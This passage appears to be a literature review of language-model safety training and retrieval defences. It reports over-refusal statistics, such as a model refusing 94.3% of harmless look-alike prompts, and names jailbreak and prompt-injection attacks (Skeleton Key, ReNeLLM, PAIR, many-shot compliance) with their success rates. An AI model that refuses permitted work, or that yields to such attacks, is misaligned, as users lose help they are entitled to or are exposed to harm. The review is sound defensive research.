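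On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, RAG-Pref raised the scores of four of the five models by 0.19 to 0.29 points. The fifth, trained with SimPO, stayed at 5.84, so Halloran's statement that the method improved every model on every test is slightly too strong.

OPAD's very low scores in this comparison are weak evidence about the method, because Halloran ran it with the principle for harmlessness, while AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench mostly measure how helpful answers to ordinary instructions are. Zhu and colleagues wrote a separate principle for each task.

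### Contrastive information

Halloran attributes RAG-Pref's advantage over ordinary RAG to contrastive information, the extra information that the rejected examples give about the answer. The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the request, Y the answer, and Z⁺ and Z⁻ the retrieved chosen and rejected examples. A standard identity gives

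I(Y; Z⁺, Z⁻ | X) = I(Y; Z⁺ | X) + I(Y; Z⁻ | X, Z⁺).

The left side is the information from both sets of examples. The first term on the right is the information from chosen examples alone, as in ordinary RAG, and the second is the contrastive information. Mutual information is never negative, so RAG-Pref provides at least as much information as ordinary RAG.

The proof is correct, but it has no bearing on whether the answers become safer. It would hold equally if Z⁻ were unrelated text, or if the instruction told the model to imitate the rejected examples. A model that refuses 90% of the time is as uncertain about refusing as one that refuses 10% of the time, at about 0.47 bits. A model whose refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% would therefore be much less safe but no more or less uncertain.

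The theorem also fits the algorithm poorly. RAG-Pref always retrieves the same examples for the same request, so X determines Z⁺ and Z⁻, and all three terms in the identity are zero. The examples still change the answer because they change the prompt, but this can increase uncertainty about the answer as well as reduce it. If an example raises a model's refusal rate from 1% to 50%, uncertainty about whether the model will refuse rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

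Halloran estimated contrastive information by comparing the perplexity of answers written with no retrieval, with ordinary RAG and with RAG-Pref. Averaged over the five models, it made up 29.3% of RAG-Pref's total information on AlpacaEval 2 and 31.9% on MT-Bench. This share did not predict how useful the rejected examples were. On AlpacaEval 2, the SimPO model had the lowest share, 16.3%, but gained the most from adding rejected examples, 3.5 points. The fine-tuned model had the highest share, 61.8%, and gained 1.2 points. Halloran did not measure contrastive information on the refusal task.

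The refusal experiments give more direct support for adding rejected examples. RAG-Pref's refusal rates were on average 2.8 times those of ordinary RAG, which lowered refusals on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Halloran links this drop to the weakened refusals that An and colleagues observed with Wikipedia passages. But *MCP Safety Training* put ordinary RAG at a disadvantage by giving it a store of only harmless requests. The retrieved examples therefore included no attacks or refusals, and the model was instructed to imitate compliant examples. A fairer baseline would retrieve refusals of similar requests without showing any rejected answers.

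### Retrieving refusals alone

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a method much like that baseline. Safety Context Retrieval (SCR) keeps a pool of harmful requests, each with a safe response. It finds the stored requests most similar to the user's and puts them in the prompt with their responses, after a general instruction to be safe and ethical. The main pool contains 50,000 undisguised requests. When a new attack appears, the developer adds harmful requests disguised in the same way, with safe responses.

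*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) introduced in-context defence, which puts the same few example refusals before every request. SCR develops this idea by choosing refusals to suit each request. The table shows average attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. For each of the last three attacks, the pool included 100 examples of that attack.

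| Attack | No defence | Fixed refusals | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard suffixes added to the request | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| Many examples of harmful compliance | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| Automated rewriting (TAP) | 29.8% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

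Retrieved refusals worked better than fixed ones against every attack. SCR used no rejected answers, so retrieval can strengthen a model's refusals without showing it examples of what to avoid. The experiment can't show whether SCR would match RAG-Pref on tool requests, because the two papers use different attacks and measures.

SCR also depends less on finding near-copies than RAG-Pref's test might suggest. It cut the success rates of the first four attacks by between half and nine-tenths, even though the pool held no specially added examples of them. Attacks that rewrite the request automatically were harder to stop than the standard suffixes. For two new attacks, Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, adding only 8 to 16 examples to the pool was enough for the retriever to find the right kind of example almost every time.

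Protection still varied by model. Skeleton Key succeeded against Qwen 42.9% of the time without a defence, 48.0% with fixed refusals and 32.6% with SCR. On Llama, SCR cut the attack's success rate from 52.0% to 10.2%. Like RAG-Pref, SCR therefore relies on the model's ability to use the examples it is given.

It needed more memory and time than RAG-Pref because the embedding model had 7 billion parameters. Using four examples nearly doubled memory use, from 30.3 to 59.5 GB, and raised the time for a general knowledge test from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds.

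Chen, Wei and colleagues call SCR harmless to ordinary performance. Average accuracy stayed at 63.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and fell from 70.3% to 69.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On programming problems, Llama's score fell by 4.3 points and Qwen's rose by 11.6. These tests are poor at detecting over-refusal because they contain few questions that look dangerous. The risk is greatest for harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. SCR can retrieve only refusals, and the closest ones may concern killing people. RAG-Pref can also retrieve examples of helpful answers, which might reduce the problem, but there are no published XSTest results for either method.

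*Safety Context Injection* (2026) replaces examples with an assessment of the request. A separate safety component analyses the request and writes a structured report with a risk category and a recommendation. The answering model reads this report along with the request. In principle, the report can classify a request that looks alarming as harmless, which a pool of refusals can't do, but the answering model then depends on another model's judgment.

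## What developers report about their own training recipes

Most of the models in the retrieval experiments had already been through their developers' safety training. Developers' reports show what this training looks like at full scale, and some give scores after each stage. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because the prompts, the source of the answers, the loss and the number of updates usually all change between stages. Each stage also starts from the model that the previous one produced.

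Two reports from 2024 describe the data mixes in open training recipes. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes preference pairs that compare the fine-tuned model's answers with those of other models. Ai2 called these data on-policy, but Guo and colleagues use the term more strictly, requiring the current model to write both answers. Meta trained Llama 3 with repeated rounds of DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its preference data included both adversarial prompts and harmless borderline ones. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data in fine-tuning than the 70-billion-parameter model to become about as safe.

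### Where Olmo 3's preference pairs come from

Ai2's newer recipe leaves the model's own answers out of the preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters in a Think version, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

Most of the DPO data are off-policy pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. No judge compared the two, because the larger model's answer is nearly always better. The Instruct data also include off-policy pairs from a pool of about 20 other models. GPT-4.1 scored four answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became the pair. Two of the four always came from weak models, because an earlier version with mostly strong models had produced too little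 contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

Ettinger and colleagues defend this choice with a controlled test of general ability. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on only the chosen answers, which came from Qwen3 32B, lowered its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on pairs of these answers and the weak model's raised the average to 72.9. The model could still learn from the contrast between the paired answers, even though it had nothing left to gain from imitating Qwen3 32B.

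Reinforcement learning then uses newly generated answers and a variant of GRPO that doesn't penalize drift from the reference model. To save time, the system updates the weights while the model is still generating answers, so several versions of the model may contribute to one answer. Programs check answers to math and coding problems and whether answers follow precise instructions, while Qwen3 32B judges general chat. The prompts have no separate safety category.

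### Safety after each stage

Each cell below gives results after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The safety average covers six tests, and higher is safer. The last two columns come from WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look like them.

| Model | Safety average | Safe answers on HarmBench | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
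|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 87.7% → 94.3% → 94.9% | 80.9% → 72.5% → 69.1% | 11.9% → 3.6% → 2.0% |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 | 90.5% → 93.9% → 96.0% | 83.5% → 51.5% → 60.5% | 13.1% → 0.4% → 1.2% |
| Think 7B | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 | 67.8% → 72.7% → 75.4% | 23.4% → 27.5% → 39.0% | 0.9% → 1.5% → 1.2% |
| Think 32B | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 | 66.5% → 69.7% → 73.5% | 17.6% → 17.5% → 25.6% | 0.8% → 0.4% → 0.3% |

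Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest change. Instruct 7B started from the fine-tuned Think 7B, and a second round of fine-tuning on different data raised its safety average from 65.8 to 89.5. Only about 5% of the prompts in that round concerned safety. The Instruct model also no longer writes out its reasoning, which may account for part of the gain.

DPO made the Instruct models safer on HarmBench, whose requests are mostly undisguised, but it also made them refuse fewer disguised requests, both harmful and harmless. For Instruct 7B, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless disguised requests stayed at 69 points, so the model refused less often without getting worse at distinguishing the two. For Instruct 32B, the gap fell from 70 points to 51, so the model did get worse at distinguishing them.

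Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, may explain this. Without reasoning, it refuses only 25.7% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, and the DPO data include more than 12,000 prompts from the same collection. Ettinger and colleagues describe filters for topic and for mentions of other developers' models, but none that checks whether a chosen answer is safe. Many pairs may therefore have taught Olmo to prefer a fluent harmful answer to a clumsy one. Imitation can't fully explain Olmo's results, however, because Olmo did much better than Qwen3 32B on HarmBench.

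The developers took both training and test prompts from WildJailbreak, so StrongREJECT, which they held back until the end, is a useful check. Instruct 32B's safety score on StrongREJECT fell from 95.5 to 89.3 after DPO, then rose to 91.7 after reinforcement learning. This is the same pattern as on WildJailbreak, but with a much smaller drop.

Training for longer produced the most surprising result. Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning of Think 32B from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the model as Olmo 3.1. The safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6, and refusals of disguised harmful requests rose from 25.6% to 71.7%. Refusals of harmless requests that look similar also rose, from 0.3% to 7.7%. Ettinger and colleagues don't explain the increase in safety. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, which include safety prompts, so the judge may have been rewarding refusals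 that matched a reference answer. If that guess is right, the recipe contained a small safety reward after all.

The safety average is a poor guide to over-refusal. K2-V2 Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from another developer, scored 88.5, higher than every Think model, even though it refused 94.3% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Those prompts count for only a twelfth of the average. XSTest is the only other test in the average that penalises needless refusals, and its score mixes safe and unsafe prompts.

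### OpenAI's reward for safe and helpful answers

Closed developers publish less about their data, but OpenAI has described one change to its reward in detail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to either comply or refuse. o3 gave full details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

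Their replacement, safe-completion training, scores the answer instead of the decision to refuse. One reward model gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of the content policy. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h · s.

A response that is a clear violation scores zero, however useful it is. A bare refusal scores close to zero, even if the request was for a bomb recipe. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests a legal alternative counts as indirectly helpful and can score well.

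Multiplying the scores can still favor some borderline violations over safe answers. Suppose a safe overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. A detailed answer with h = 0.9 earns only 0.45 if s = 0.5, but 0.63 if s = 0.7. The method therefore relies on the safety model to give dangerous detail a low enough score.

Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with one that differed only in its safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT conversations, with four answers to each. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with crime. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and one that adds safety information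 scores 2, so much of the gain could come from better refusals.

The human ratings in these tests are more convincing than the model grader's scores, because the grader rewards much the same behaviour as the training did. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

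GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with the new method, was 9 points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence of the reward's effect, although the fine-tuning examples also differed within that pair. Yuan and colleagues report helpfulness on harmless prompts but no separate over-refusal rate.

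### System cards and retrieval

Developers now publish system cards, safety reports on individual models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a much more capable successor to GPT-5. On difficult requests drawn from real conversations, Astra was at least as safe as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when it flags a user as high-risk, so the model's over-refusal rate depends on the user.

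A new model may not improve at both refusing malicious requests and avoiding over-refusal. In cybersecurity tests with its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure doesn't measure whether legitimate security work became harder.

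Neither OpenAI's safe-completion tests nor Ai2's safety benchmarks compare one model's refusals with and without retrieved documents. Some of OpenAI's tests come close, including one that uses conversations in which Astra can act through connected services. Astra was better than its predecessor at avoiding harmful actions in that test, but both models had access to the services, so the test can't show how the services affected refusals.

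Other tests concern prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document. On a set of 1,810 such attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. An and colleagues found a different danger, in which the documents contained no instructions and the harmful request came from the user.

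Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 measured how search affects accuracy. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B answered 3.3% of a set of factual questions correctly from memory and 79.2% with search and browsing tools. The team had also fine-tuned the model on thousands of recorded search sessions, so a safety test with the same tools would have been informative.

### Stage scores beside the controlled experiments

Developers agree most clearly on what to reward. Yuan and colleagues, and Zhan and colleagues in their work on search agents, found that a model can become both safer and more helpful if training rewards the quality of its safe answers. Chen and colleagues' Beacon also needed a helpfulness reward to reduce over-refusal. All three groups used on-policy training, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of on-policy sampling itself.

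Olmo's reinforcement learning had mixed results for safety, as did training search agents only for correctness. After reinforcement learning on fresh samples without an explicit safety reward, safety improved somewhat in both Think models, declined slightly in Instruct 7B and changed little in Instruct 32B. Think 32B's long training run shows that the change in safety can be large, but nobody has isolated its cause.

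Olmo's results on general ability support Sun and colleagues' idea that a model may learn best from answers written by others first and from its own answers later. In single runs on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the average over ten benchmarks was 72.7 after DPO alone, 71.9 after reinforcement learning alone and 74.1 after both. The test did not include safety.

Olmo's results are less directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that models trained on pairs from mixed sources were less safe than models trained on their own answers. Olmo's Instruct models lost some resistance to disguised requests after DPO on other models' answers, but they improved on HarmBench at the same stage, and Ai2 reports no run on self-generated pairs from the same starting point.

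Olmo's scores also don't show whether online training is safer than offline training, because its DPO data contained thousands of safety prompts while its reinforcement learning had no safety category. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, trained DPO and PPO on the same safety data. HarmBench scores from different papers can't be compared directly either, because Ettinger and colleagues used WildGuard as the judge, while other groups used Llama Guard or HarmBench's own classifier.

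The safety tax is just as hard to measure from stage scores, because the later stages also train mathematics, code and chat, which can hide any loss from the safety data. Ai2 tested for it more directly in a smaller experiment that removed the safety prompts from a trial set of DPO data. The average on nine general benchmarks fell from 54.3 to 51.0, whereas a safety tax would have made it rise. Nearly all of the drop came from one coding test and AlpacaEval, and removing the instruction-following prompts lowered the average even more, so the drop may have little to do with safety.
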